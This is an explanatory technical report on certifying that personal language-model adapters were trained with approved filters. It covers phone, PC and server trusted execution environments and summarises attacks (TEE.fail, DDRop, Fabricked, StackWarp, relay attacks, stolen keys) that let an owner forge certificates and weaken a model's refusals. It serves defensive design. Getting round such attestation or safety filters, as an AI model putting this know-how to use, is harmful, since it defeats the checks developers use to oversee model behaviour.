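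Google shipped the Android Virtualization Framework on the Pixel 6 and 6 Pro but did not enable it by default, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Getting started with Android Virtualization Framework*. The instructions for enabling it begin with unlocking the bootloader, and a phone that stays unlocked would fail the check on how it booted.

The device must also support attestation. The Android Open Source Project strongly recommends it from Android 15 onwards, but manufacturers can turn it off. Android Authority reported in 2024, based on a copy of Google's requirements for chipmakers, that Android 16 would make it compulsory for protected virtual machines.

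### Closed to outside apps

The Android Open Source Project's *Android Virtualization Framework API* states that third-party apps can't currently use these virtual machines. Android 14 allowed only privileged system apps to start one, and Android 15 extended this to all preinstalled apps. An owner can grant the permission to another app over a cable for development, but this isn't practical for a product with millions of customers.

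A phone maker could use a protected machine for training now if it handled storage carefully. Each machine can keep an encrypted disk that Android can't read, which would be a good place to store an adapter. But an attacker can replace the disk with an older copy, so it isn't a safe place to keep a count of training attempts or a record of a failed spot check. Android 16's requirements include Secretkeeper, a service that protects a machine's secrets against this kind of rollback.

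Google is starting to use the technology for personal AI. On 7 October 2026, *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) announced AISeal, a protected virtual machine for the messages, calendar entries and other personal data that an assistant uses. According to El Balad's *صندوق أسود داخل هاتفك.. سلاح جوجل الجديد لحماية رسائلك وبياناتك من الاختراق*, Google has begun to roll out the protected storage but has not named the phones that have it. Google also plans to run models inside the machine and give it direct access to the phone's AI accelerator, and has not said when. AISeal would put the owner's messages and an approved program in the same protected place, but Google has described it as a way to protect the owner's data, not to certify training.

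### Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture

Arm, which designs the processors in nearly all phones, offers a more general replacement called the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA). The hardware records which part of the system owns each 4 KB page of memory. Neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read the pages of a protected virtual machine, which Arm calls a realm. The hypervisor can still assign memory to a realm and take it back, but a small piece of trusted firmware checks every request.

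The same firmware signs an attestation token that contains a measurement of the realm's settings and initial memory. Arm designed realms to run third-party code, and the Android Open Source Project lists them as a place where Android's protected virtual machines can run. A training program written for pKVM might therefore move to CCA with few changes.

No phone on sale appears to offer realms yet. Wang and colleagues wrote that hardware for confidential virtual machines was not available on mobile devices, and Abdollahi and colleagues tested their work on prototypes of the architecture.

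If a phone trained an adapter in one realm and answered questions in another, each realm would need its own copy of the base model, because CCA normally doesn't let realms share protected memory. Abdollahi and colleagues changed the firmware so that two realms can share memory after each has checked the other's attestation. Sharing a language model this way cut total memory use by 17% to 44%.

### iPhones and Macs

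Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor inside the company's main chips, with its own operating system. It protects the passcode, face or fingerprint data, and encryption keys. Other companies' apps can use it to create keys and sign data with them, but it runs only Apple's code and has far too little capacity to train a language model.

The closest thing to attestation that Apple offers outside developers is App Attest, introduced in 2020. The app creates a key in the Secure Enclave, and Apple's servers certify that the key belongs to a genuine Apple device and a genuine copy of the app. The app can then sign data with the key, including a hash of the six entries in a training certificate.

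The App Attest certificate identifies the app by its developer and its name in Apple's system, but doesn't include a hash of the code. The developer therefore learns roughly as much as from Android's key attestation, but less about the operating system. Apple's developer documentation warns that App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system, so a valid signature doesn't rule out an altered training program, as on Android.

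App Attest provides two useful counts. Every signature includes a number that rises with each use of the key, and Apple can report roughly how many keys an app has attested on the same device in the past 30 days. A developer could use the second count to spot someone who keeps reinstalling the app. But neither count includes a training run that the owner discards without asking for a signature.

Apple could do much more than other developers because it controls the chip, the operating system and the signing keys. It could build the training program into iOS so that the phone checks it at startup, isolate the program from the rest of the system, and have the Secure Enclave sign the certificate. Apple's published kernel code already refers to isolated components called exclaves, which outside developers can't create. Geyko and colleagues showed that the iPhone's GPU is fast enough for the training.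 But Apple does not appear to have announced attested training, and another company couldn't add it without Apple's help.

### Windows PCs

In 2015 Intel began including SGX, a TEE that any developer could program, in its Core processors for PCs, but it dropped SGX from the 11th generation onwards. SGX usually had 128 MB of protected memory, of which programs could use about 93 MB. The base model in the running example, with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits each, takes 1.5 GB, or 16 times the usable memory. A single layer needs only about 50 MB, so an old PC could recompute one layer at a time as a spot check. But in April 2025 Intel closed the attestation service that most of these consumer chips relied on. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP have room for a whole model, but they are features of server processors.

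Windows now offers a software substitute called a VBS enclave. An app can load a library of its own code into memory that the hypervisor keeps out of reach of the normal Windows system, so even an administrator can't read it from Windows. Outside developers can write enclaves if they sign them with a certificate from Microsoft's signing service. Windows can produce a signed report that identifies the enclave and has room for the hash of a training certificate.

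The verifier also has to know that the PC started a genuine hypervisor, and for this it needs the TPM, a security chip or firmware equivalent that Windows 11 requires. A TPM doesn't run outside programs. It holds registers that software can extend but not overwrite:

new value = H( old value, hash of the next component )

Each stage of the startup hashes the next stage and extends a TPM register with the hash before running that stage. If one component differs, the final register value also differs, and nothing that loads later can restore the expected value. The TPM signs the register values together with the verifier's nonce, and the record can include the key that signs enclave reports. A TPM alone could attest to a training program only if trusted software also measured that program.

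A VBS enclave can call only a limited set of Windows functions, so a developer would have to adapt the machine learning framework. The enclave also can't protect work on the GPU, and Nvidia's consumer GeForce cards lack the confidential mode of its server GPUs. A PC could train on the unprotected GPU and have the enclave repeat a random sample of steps, as in Ge and colleagues' design, or train more slowly on the CPU.

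### Memory and time for the running example

The 1.5 GB for the base model is only part of what training needs. For one example of 512 tokens, with the adapter described earlier and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a rough estimate is:

| Item | Memory |
|---|---|
| Base model at 4 bits per weight | 1,500 MB |
| Adapter weights, gradients and Adam's two running averages, at 32 bits | 44 MB |
| The input to each of the 28 layers, at 16 bits | 88 MB |
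| Intermediate results inside one layer | about 50 MB |
| A score for every possible next token, with its gradient | 524 MB |
| Total | about 2.2 GB |

When a model answers a question, it can discard most of a layer's intermediate results as soon as the next layer has its input. Training uses them again, because gradients are computed from the last layer back to the first. The estimate assumes that the program saves only each layer's input and recomputes the rest, which adds roughly one more pass through the model. Saving all the intermediate results would bring the total to about 3.5 GB. Geyko and colleagues measured a peak of 4.1 GB on their longest examples, while Song and Tang got below 1 GB with more elaborate memory-saving methods.

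Wang and colleagues have already protected more memory than the 2.2 GB that training would need. Their 8-billion-parameter model took 7.9 GB at 8 bits per weight, and even their 3-billion-parameter model took 3.3 GB. The difficulty is that training may need the memory for hours, whereas TZ-LLM needs it only while generating an answer. On a phone with 8 GB, 2.2 GB is more than a quarter of the memory, so training would probably have to run overnight while the phone charges.

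Without an accelerator, training time depends on how much the owner has written. The main processor on Wang and colleagues' board took 164 seconds to run a 512-token prompt through the 8-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model should take about 62 seconds. Training with recomputation needs roughly three times as much arithmetic, so it should take about 185 seconds. At that rate, each pass would take an hour for 400 messages of 20 words (about 10,000 tokens) and about 20 hours for 400 texts of 512 tokens.

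A current phone or desktop should be faster than the board, so training entirely on the main processor may be practical for short messages. That makes Windows enclaves and today's protected machines more promising than their lack of an accelerator suggests. Adapting a model to someone's long emails or documents would still need a protected GPU or NPU, and NPUs designed to run trained models may not support all the calculations training requires.

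### How coverage multiplies

Each requirement removes some devices, and the losses multiply. The following shares are illustrative, not measurements. If 30% of devices have a usable TEE, 40% of those have enough memory and 70% of those have current security patches, then

0.30 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.084

or 8.4% of devices pass. Out of 1,000 devices, 300 pass the first test, 120 the first two and 84 all three.

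Each percentage must be a share of the devices that passed the previous test, because new, expensive phones tend to have a TEE, plenty of memory and recent patches together. If 40% of *all* devices had enough memory, and these included every device with a usable TEE, the memory test would remove no devices and the result would be 21%. Separate survey figures for the three features wouldn't show how much they overlap.

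Google's estimate for Play Integrity's update rule implies that about 85% of phones that otherwise passed had security updates from the past year. Using that figure instead of 70% raises the result only from 8.4% to 10.3%. The other two shares matter more, but there is little public data on them. Google's catalogue doesn't show how many people own each of the 361 models, or how many of those phones can attest a protected machine.

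Outside developers currently do not have permission to run the code on Android, so for them the figure is zero. The 8.4% would apply to a phone maker or to a developer whose app comes preinstalled.

The share of phones that qualify should rise slowly as people replace their phones. If every phone sold from now on qualified and people kept their phones for four years, about half of all phones would qualify after two years. Owners would also have to keep installing patches.

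### Devices that can't attest

With the illustrative figures, a developer has to decide what to do about the other 916 devices in every 1,000.

Allowing devices that can't attest to train unchecked keeps the service available to everyone, and the attested devices would still report accidents such as an outdated filter. But it offers no protection against a determined owner, who can use a device that can't attest. If 1,000 people among a million want to weaken their model's refusals, all 1,000 can do this, however strong the attestation is on other devices.

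Denying personalization closes that route but refuses over 90% of users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. It also makes a leaked attestation key more valuable. People with less money are refused more often because they tend to buy cheaper phones, which have less memory, and to buy them second-hand and keep them longer. Old phones stop receiving patches even if their owners want them.

As a compromise, the developer could give these owners a weaker form of personalization. The phone could add relevant records to the prompt instead of training an adapter, though personal details in the prompt can also weaken refusals. Alternatively, the developer could allow unchecked adapters only offline. That limits some kinds of harm, but a model can still give dangerous instructions without a connection.

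The remaining choice is to train on an attested server, which would work for nearly any phone and for outside developers as well as manufacturers. The owner would have to send private messages off the device, and people who can't afford a recent phone would have no other way to get the same service.

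## Attacks that defeat attestation: DDRop, TEE.fail, Fabricked and StackWarp

Even a device that met every requirement for attested training could produce a false certificate if its owner defeated its hardware protections. Between October 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks on current TEEs. All four mainly affect server processors, and none directly breaks a phone. But much of the evidence that attested training can work comes from the same processors. PAL*M ran on Intel TDX, and VerifiableFL ran on AMD SEV-SNP.

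### What each failure does to the certificate

Attestation can fail because an attacker reads secrets inside the TEE, alters the computation, takes the attestation key, or relays genuine evidence from another machine. The table has five rows because an attacker can alter the computation in two ways, by changing the running program or by changing its stored measurement.

| What the attacker does | Certificate entries that can be false |
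|---|---|
| Reads the TEE's secrets | None |
| Changes the program while it runs | Base model, filter, data commitment, adapter |
| Changes the stored measurement | Training code, and everything the code reports |
| Takes the attestation key | All six |
| Relays evidence from another machine | None, but they describe the other machine's run |

Reading secrets from the TEE can do harm even when the attacker is the owner, who already has the messages. The TEE may also hold the prompts of a refusal test, the weights of an encrypted base model, the random choices for spot checks, or the attestation key.

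If an attacker changes a program while it is running, the training-code entry still matches the approved program, because the hardware measured the program before the change. The changed program supplies the other entries, so they can be false.

Someone who has stolen the key can sign the developer's newest nonce within seconds, for a training run that never took place, so the nonce no longer proves anything either.

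A relay attack weakens a training certificate less than most other uses of attestation, because the certificate contains the adapter's hash and an owner can't use it for a different file. But the attack gets around any rule that applies to a particular device, such as a limit on training attempts or a requirement that the device run a certified loader.

### Reading encrypted memory

Server processors encrypt the data they write to memory, so someone who taps the connection to the memory chips sees only ciphertext. The TEE.fail attack can recover some of this data without breaking the encryption. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) explains that a passive device on the connection records the ciphertext, and the attacker builds a dictionary matching each ciphertext to its value. This works for data with few possible values, as long as the same value in the same place always produces the same ciphertext.

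Suppose a memory location always holds one of 32 values. An attacker who knows the encrypted form of all 32 can read the location by looking up its ciphertext. A 256-bit signing key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, far too many to list this way. But a program that signs with the key also handles smaller intermediate values, which can reveal the key.

The researchers, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that still had fully trusted status. They estimated that hobbyists could do this for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment. The attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, and the attack takes three minutes, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Certificates signed with the stolen key pass the verifier's check that the firmware is up to date.

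AMD's separate security processor holds the root signing key, which should limit the damage, but the virtual TPM's key in VerifiableFL's prototype would still be at risk.

Similar devices had already worked on older servers with DDR4 memory. Intel names two, WireTap and Battering RAM. KU Leuven says its researchers built the Battering RAM hardware for less than 50 euros.

### Getting the hardware to sign a false measurement

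DDRop and Fabricked falsify the measurement in a report without taking the key, and the hardware signs the report as usual. This is possible because the hardware measures a protected virtual machine at launch, stores the result in main memory with the machine's other control data, and copies it into reports that it may sign much later. Anyone who can overwrite the stored copy can get a genuine signature on a measurement of their choice.

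The processor normally blocks such changes with tables that control access to each page of memory. In both attacks, some of the writes that set up these tables never reach memory.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) uses a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the motherboard. The board makes the module discard selected writes and keep its old contents. The processor doesn't detect this because its memory encryption keeps data secret but doesn't guarantee freshness (that a page is the latest version), so an old page decrypts just as well as a current one.

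The parts for DDRop cost $159 per board if someone builds ten, not counting labor or the original research. Earlier DDR5 devices were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. DDRop runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The rest of the attack happens in software, so the attacker has to visit the machine only once.

On Intel TDX, the researchers used DDRop to give a rogue virtual machine the measurement of a legitimate one, and the TDX firmware returned a valid report for it. In personal training, someone could use this attack to run a program with no filter and still get a certificate that lists the approved code. TDX has an optional mode with stronger integrity checks, but the researchers say it would protect only other people's virtual machines. An owner who wants a false certificate could still forge a measurement for their own machine. DDRop can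 also interfere with protected machines on AMD processors, but the researchers report forged attestation only for TDX.

*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) forged reports on AMD SEV-SNP with software alone. AMD's server processors consist of several small chips joined by an internal network, Infinity Fabric. At startup, firmware from the motherboard's manufacturer configures some of the routes on this network. AMD doesn't trust that firmware, so its security processor checks the configuration before turning on SEV-SNP. But it did not check that the firmware had locked the routes against later changes. An attacker who controlled the firmware and the hypervisor could therefore divert the security processor's writes, including those that set up the table protecting memory.

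In tests on a Zen 5 server processor, the forged report matched the genuine one every time. Schlüter and colleagues had no suitable motherboard for testing Zen 3 or Zen 4. They suggest that the security processor check the lock or set it itself, and a firmware update could add either change. They also want the network to route the security processor's writes by the rules for memory, which might require a new generation of processors. AMD told them that mitigation was possible, and they kept the flaw confidential so that AMD could arrange patches before publication.

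Both attacks can also put someone else's virtual machine into debug mode, which lets the host read its memory. The attacker can't set the encrypted debug flag directly, but overwriting it with random data has a 50% chance of turning it on, which gives a 97% chance of success within five attempts (1 − 0.5⁵). Schlüter and colleagues needed 1.97 attempts on average, which took 1.59 milliseconds, and the virtual machine could not detect the failures. Attestation reports include the flag, so a report requested at the end of training might reveal the change. In DDRop, though, the attacker copies the memory and then restores the original data, so later reports look normal. Someone could use this to read a refusal test's prompts from a TEE that still passes attestation.

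Ordinary flaws in trusted firmware can have the same effect. In a joint review of TDX with Microsoft, Intel examined 29 possible lines of attack and confirmed six vulnerabilities. Three of them undermined TDX's main protections by letting an attacker either forge attestation data or take control of the firmware module that enforces TDX.

### Changing a program after its measurement

StackWarp changes what a protected program does without changing its measurement. A running program uses a part of memory called the stack to store temporary values and return addresses, which are the places where it resumes when a function ends. The stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) show how the host can move this pointer inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine, so that the program reads the wrong value or resumes in the wrong place. The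 attacker must control the hypervisor and run a second thread alongside the virtual machine, according to The Hacker News (2026).

Suppose a filter returns 0 for a rejected message and 1 for an accepted one. If the pointer has moved, the training program might read a leftover 1 and train on a message that the filter rejected. The certificate would still list the right filter, because that filter did run. Nobody has demonstrated this on a training program. The attacks listed by CISPA, the researchers' institute, target RSA keys and two programs, OpenSSH and sudo, that decide who may log in or act as an administrator.

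A control-flow log like Sentinel's could reveal that a function had returned to the wrong place. It would not reveal a wrong value unless the log tracked that variable or the value sent the program down an unexpected path.

StackWarp affects AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 5 processors. AMD has released patches for the microcode, the low-level instructions inside the processor, and a server can load these patches while running.

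### Physical access outside the threat model

The four attacks differ most in the access they need and in whether an update can fix them.

| Attack | Access | Cost | Effect on attestation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (2025) | Memory connection and operating system kernel | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys taken from Intel servers | None planned by AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | One visit to the memory connection, then control of the host's software | $159 in parts | False measurement signed on Intel TDX | Memory encryption with freshness |
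| Fabricked (2026) | Startup firmware and hypervisor | No special equipment | False measurement signed on AMD SEV-SNP | Firmware that checks or sets the lock |
| StackWarp (2026) | Hypervisor and a parallel thread | No special equipment | Correct measurement of a program that then misbehaves | Microcode patches |

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel also emphasizes, in its notice on WireTap and Battering RAM, that both attacks assume an attacker with direct access to the hardware.

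This position is defensible for a cloud company's data center, where the most likely attacker has broken into the software remotely and the company can control who enters the building. De Meulemeester and colleagues disagree even there, because confidential computing is supposed to protect data from the cloud company itself. They point out that an employee could install the device, someone could tamper with a server during delivery, or a government could compel access.

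An owner at home already has the access these scenarios require, so a security guarantee that excludes physical attacks can't assure a developer that the owner hasn't tampered with the training.

Severity ratings can hide this problem. A table by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues lists Fabricked at 5.9 out of 10 and gives no rating for TEE.fail or WireTap, neither of which has an official vulnerability number. A developer who looked only at rated vulnerabilities would miss TEE.fail, which extracts attestation keys.

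Patches can stop StackWarp and probably the forgeries in Fabricked. A firmware update might block particular uses of DDRop, but the underlying weakness remains until the processor can detect old data. One solution is a tree of hashes over memory, like VerifiableFL's tree over messages, with the root inside the processor. The 2.2 GB needed to train the example adapter contains about 34 million blocks of 64 bytes. If each hash covered eight items in the level below, the tree would have nine levels, and one write could require up to nine further updates. A cache would avoid many of these, but the extra work helps explain why a processor designed for large cloud workloads might leave out freshness checks.

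### How much applies to phones and PCs

De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop isn't a concern for everyday laptops and phones, which lack the server technologies it attacks. Phones also have no memory slot, because manufacturers solder the memory in place, often directly on top of the processor. Fitting any tap would take more skill and could easily destroy the phone.

However, TrustZone and Android's protected virtual machines control which software can access memory but don't encrypt it by themselves. On a phone with no additional encryption, an owner who managed to tap the connection could read the data without needing a dictionary. The training program would be exposed to such a tap, though an attestation key in the separate StrongBox chip should be safe.

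Fabricked depends on AMD's decision to run the motherboard manufacturer's firmware without verifying it and check the settings afterwards. Phones normally verify each stage of startup before running it. Schlüter and colleagues note that Arm's documents call for signing the entire startup chain in CCA, though they had no hardware to test this on. A phone's owner attempting a similar attack would first have to find a flaw in one of the signed stages.

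No update can remove a flaw in the first stage, because the manufacturer writes that stage permanently into the chip. In 2019, a researcher published checkm8, which exploited such a flaw in iPhones from the 4s to the X. Checkm8 didn't by itself give access to the keys in the Secure Enclave. But a comparable flaw in an Android phone could undermine attestation without exposing a key, because the secure hardware gets the boot state from the bootloader. An altered bootloader could report that the operating system is intact, and the hardware would sign that report with its genuine key.

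StackWarp depends on AMD's processor design, so it doesn't work on phones with Arm processors. Many PCs have AMD Zen processors but lack the SEV-SNP protection that StackWarp attacks. StackWarp also gives an attacker little extra power over a Windows enclave, which the hypervisor isolates, because anyone able to use StackWarp already controls the hypervisor.

A developer can protect a phone service from most server attacks by accepting only certificate chains that lead to a phone's manufacturer. A key taken from an Intel server can sign a false report, but its chain leads to Intel, so the service rejects the report.

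### Genuine evidence from another machine

A relay attack doesn't require breaking any hardware. Suppose an owner has a modified phone and an ordinary one. The developer sends a nonce to the modified phone, which forwards it to the ordinary phone and returns that phone's signed answer. The key is genuine, the measurement is on the approved list and the nonce is new, so the developer gives the modified phone access to an online service.

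The usual defense is to tie the evidence to the encrypted connection that carries it. Most connections use TLS, the protocol that protects web pages. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two ends agree on secret keys. The attesting device can put a value from the handshake into a field in the report, so the evidence should be valid only for that connection.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, formally analyse seven ways of doing this. Four use a single value: the random number in the client's first TLS message, a separate attestation nonce, a value derived from the opening of the handshake, or the attesting machine's public key. The other three combine these values. Using ProVerif, a program that searches models of protocols for attacks, they found that none prevents relay.

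A random number fails because the attacker can forward it to the genuine machine. In *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation* (Sardar, 2026), the public key fails only if someone outside the TEE has the matching private key. The result is therefore narrower than "none of seven" suggests, since three of the seven methods include the public key. An owner who can read the TEE's memory could get that private key, but someone with two phones and no technical skill could not.

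Sardar proposes attesting after the handshake, when both ends share a secret that nobody else knows:

report field = H( public key, connection secret )

In the example with two phones, the developer's connection to the modified phone has one secret and the connection between the phones has another. The ordinary phone's evidence contains the second secret, so the developer rejects that evidence. The developer's connection must end inside the TEE, because otherwise an owner who controls the operating system could copy the connection's secret. When Sardar presented the design in March 2026, he was still asking other researchers what kind of proof the design needed.

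In response to the findings, the makers of Cocos AI, a system for confidential AI workloads, published the flaw, which has a severity of 7.5 out of 10. In September 2026, Privasys, another vendor, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. According to Sardar and colleagues, systems from Edgeless Systems and Meta were still vulnerable that month.

Their analysis covers only servers that attest to clients. A phone usually connects as the client, and *PRA-TLS* (2026) deals with that case. It has two protected programs each derive a key from the machine they run on, and one of them encrypts the verifier's nonce for the other. If someone forwards the request to another machine, the keys differ and the second program can't decrypt the nonce. For servers, *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method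 that attests that the server's temporary key for each connection originated inside the TEE, and holds back outgoing data until the check succeeds.

Even perfect binding wouldn't stop an owner from borrowing ten phones and training an adapter on each. All ten certificates would be accurate, and the owner would have ten times as many chances to get an adapter that refuses less. Limiting training runs per account would do more to prevent this than limiting them per phone.

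### The cost of one stolen key

A difficult attack can still be cheap for the people who benefit from it. Suppose extracting one attestation key costs $10,000, including equipment, ruined devices and an expert's time. If the thief signs 50,000 false certificates with it, each costs

$10,000 / 50,000 = $0.20

These figures are assumed, but the reason for the low price doesn't depend on them. The extraction happens only once, and each further signature costs almost nothing. Buyers need no equipment or knowledge of hardware, so the number of people who can get around the check depends on how many will pay for a certificate, and hardly at all on how many could tap a memory chip.

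Cloud services face a similar risk from stolen keys. The IETF working draft *RATS Security Considerations* (2026) describes how an attacker with the attestation key of any machine in the world can divert a connection meant for a particular cloud company to that machine. A later version reports that formal analysis found these attacks when the evidence does not identify the individual machine.

A developer can raise the price by limiting how many certificates it accepts from each key. The table uses the same $10,000 extraction.

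| Limit on the stolen key | False certificates | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | $0.20 |
| Revoked after ten days, at 500 certificates a day | 5,000 | $2 |
| 100 certificates in total | 100 | $100 |
| Two a month for two months | 4 | $2,500 |

### Per-device keys and rate limits

The strictest limit works only if each device has its own key. If 50,000 phones shared a factory key and each trained once a month, they would produce 100,000 legitimate certificates in two months, and another 50,000 forged ones might not stand out. A phone with its own key would produce only two in that time, so a third certificate would be suspicious.

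The two-month limit in the last row matches the usual lifetime of Android's remotely provisioned keys. The limit has to apply across a phone's successive keys, or each new key would start a new allowance, but Google's privacy protections make that hard.

The price would also fall after the first extraction. If most of the $10,000 went into developing the method, extracting a key from the next phone might cost $500, and four certificates from it would cost $125 each. Published designs reduce the cost further. De Meulemeester and colleagues have released DDRop's circuit designs and software, which saves other researchers and attackers much of the work.

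Rate limits do little against an owner who can extract the key from their own phone, because that owner needs only one certificate. They mainly prevent one skilled person from supplying everyone else. Suppose 1,000 users want a model that refuses less, and ten of them can extract a key. Without limits, those ten could supply all 1,000. If each key could be used for only four certificates and each of the ten extracted only one key, they could supply at most 40 people, including themselves.

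### Revocation when no key is missing

Revocation works best against a stolen key when somebody has noticed the theft. It works less well against DDRop and Fabricked, because they don't steal the key. Every affected device has a valid key and an approved measurement, so the developer can't tell which ones have been attacked and has to reject a whole class of hardware or firmware. This is reasonable once a patch exists, because honest owners can install it. On SEV-SNP, the signing key depends partly on the version of the trusted firmware, so a chip with old firmware can't easily pass as an updated one.

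If there is no patch, the choice is much harder. Suppose 200,000 devices have an unfixable flaw and 20 owners exploit it. Rejecting all of the devices would exclude 199,980 honest owners, while accepting them would let the other 20 forge certificates. The developer could instead let these devices train but deny their adapters access to the most sensitive online services.

### Designs that protect only integrity

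VerifiableFL's exclaves are meant to prevent forgery even if their contents leak. Guo and colleagues intend the signing key to stay in the security processor. If it does, an attacker using a tap like TEE.fail's could read everything in an exclave but couldn't use it to forge a record.

The other three attacks change data, and an exclave works only if nobody can do that. Fabricked could make the security processor sign a false code measurement, and StackWarp could divert an exclave's program after the measurement. Both work against SEV-SNP, so a verifier would need to require patched firmware there too.

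## Training personal adapters on attested servers

If the training runs on a server, the phone's owner can't tamper with it by tapping a memory connection or unlocking a bootloader. The phone encrypts the messages and sends them to a TEE in a data centre, which trains the adapter and either returns it or keeps it sealed. PAL*M has shown that an attested server can train adapters with little overhead.

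The person who most needs convincing is now the owner. The developer, or a cloud company working for it, controls the machine and could misuse the messages. The attestation therefore runs in the opposite direction:

1. The phone sends the server a nonce.
2. The server's hardware signs a report containing the nonce, the program's measurement and a public key whose private half stays in the TEE.
3. The phone compares the measurement with a public list of approved programs.
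4. The phone encrypts the messages with that public key and sends them.
5. The TEE filters the messages and trains the adapter.
6. The TEE encrypts the adapter and deletes the messages.

Apple, Google and Meta have built much of this for answering questions, though not for training personal adapters.

### Private Cloud Compute

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes PCC, the system Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for a phone's own model. The servers use Apple's chips and attest their software to the user's device. The device encrypts a request only for servers whose measurements appear in a public log, from which Apple can't remove a release without detection. The servers delete the request after answering it, and they have no remote shell through which staff could look at it.

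Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their TEEs' protection, but Apple plans for a skilled attacker with physical access. Apple photographs each server's components in high resolution, seals the case with a tamper switch and inspects the machine again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. To limit the damage if an attack succeeds, the user's device encrypts each request for only a few servers, and a relay run by another company hides the device's address. Someone who compromised one server would see a small share of requests and couldn't choose which users they came from.

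In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres, using Intel TDX, Nvidia GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel servers and forged TDX measurements, so Intel's signature alone would be weak evidence. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that attestation of components that could leak user data relies on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during a summer preview.

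InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes systems architect Jonathan Sandhu, who asks what happens if Google has to comply with a government request that Apple would fight. As long as the protections hold, Google can hand over only encrypted data, but it has physical access to the machines.

PCC runs models but apparently doesn't train them. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' documents, reports that Apple expanded its PCC security guide on 7 July 2026. In ConductAtlas's copy, the contents page lists applications for answering questions, generating images and synthesising speech, but none for training. Training would also conflict with Apple's promise to retain nothing after a response, because an adapter is made from the user's messages and kept.

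### What outsiders can check

Apple publishes the software image of every production release, some of the source code, and tools for running the server software on a Mac. Its 2024 terms allow it to publish an image up to 90 days after the release enters the log. Devices accept any release in the log, so someone who trained an adapter once a month could complete three runs before outsiders had seen the program.

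In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices and confirmed that it uses the Private Cloud Compute (PCC) protocol. But nobody outside Apple can rebuild the published programs from source and get identical files, so reading the source doesn't establish what the servers run. For example, the source code checks the signature on a token that shows a device may use PCC, yet the servers accepted tokens with the signature erased. Tokens meant for a single request also worked between two and five times. These flaws affect access to the service but don't let anyone decrypt a request.

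Most TEE software has the same problem. *They don't care about this* (2026) examined 115 projects, interviewed 12 SGX developers, and found that outsiders usually can't reproduce the builds. *Attestable Audit* (2026) offers an alternative that lets a company keep its code private. The company compiles the program inside a TEE, which signs a hash of the source code together with the measurement of the compiled program. The user then knows which source code produced the running program, but someone trustworthy still has to examine that source.

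Outside inspection has found a serious flaw in PCC even without reproducible builds. MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026) describes a bug that could have let an attacker with a privileged position on the network obtain sensitive information. According to Cyber Security News, Apple paid the researcher who reported it $150,000. Until Apple fixed the bug, an affected server would still have passed attestation, because it was running approved software.

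### An approved program that keeps a copy

Approved software could also retain data deliberately. Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, built two programs that process photographs. The programs returned identical files for 27 pictures and passed the same attestation and log checks, but one also saved a gradient of about 48 KB. From this gradient, the researchers almost perfectly reconstructed the 64 × 64 version of each picture that the program had learned from.

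The reconstruction works because the gradient of a network's first layer can contain a scaled copy of the input. For one unit with weights w, input x and bias b:

output = w · x + b

gradient for w = δx

gradient for b = δ

Here δ is how much the error changes with the unit's output. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives x. If δ is 0.02 and one entry in the gradient for w is 0.01, the corresponding pixel was 0.5.

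Husain and Nguyen used their own simulation of PCC and don't claim that Apple retains photographs. They approved both programs themselves, and anyone who read the second program's code would have found the part that saved the gradient. The experiment shows that a valid attestation and a log entry don't rule out retention, so the user's protection depends on someone inspecting the program.

For photographs, Husain and Nguyen recommend an explicit rule against learning, along with limits on storage and outgoing communication. An adapter service has to learn from the messages, so only the limits can apply. Nothing derived from the messages would be allowed to leave the TEE except the adapter, which would have to be encrypted. Encryption matters because the adapter is large enough to hold a lot of private text. At six bytes per word, 400 messages of 20 words take about 48 KB, less than a hundredth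 of the 5.5 MB adapter.

### Google's and Meta's services

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, runs Gemini models on its own AI chips for features such as summaries of recordings on Pixel phones. Meta's Private Processing, announced in April 2025, summarises WhatsApp messages on servers with AMD's SEV-SNP and Nvidia's protected GPUs. In both, the server sends an attestation to the user's device, and a relay hides the device's address. Meta promised to record its approved programs in a log run by another company and to give researchers the software images. NCC Group, a security firm, reviewed Google's service and found a timing flaw in the relay that could have helped identify users. Both services were designed to run finished models rather than train personal ones.

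Google's confidential federated computation comes closer to training. Each phone encrypts its data under a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it, and a TEE releases the decryption key only to those programs. An early use was finding new words that people type on Google's keyboard. The results combine many people's data, with noise added to hide each person's contribution, whereas a personal adapter has to preserve what is particular to one person. Still, the same kind of policy could allow one training run on a person's messages and nothing else.

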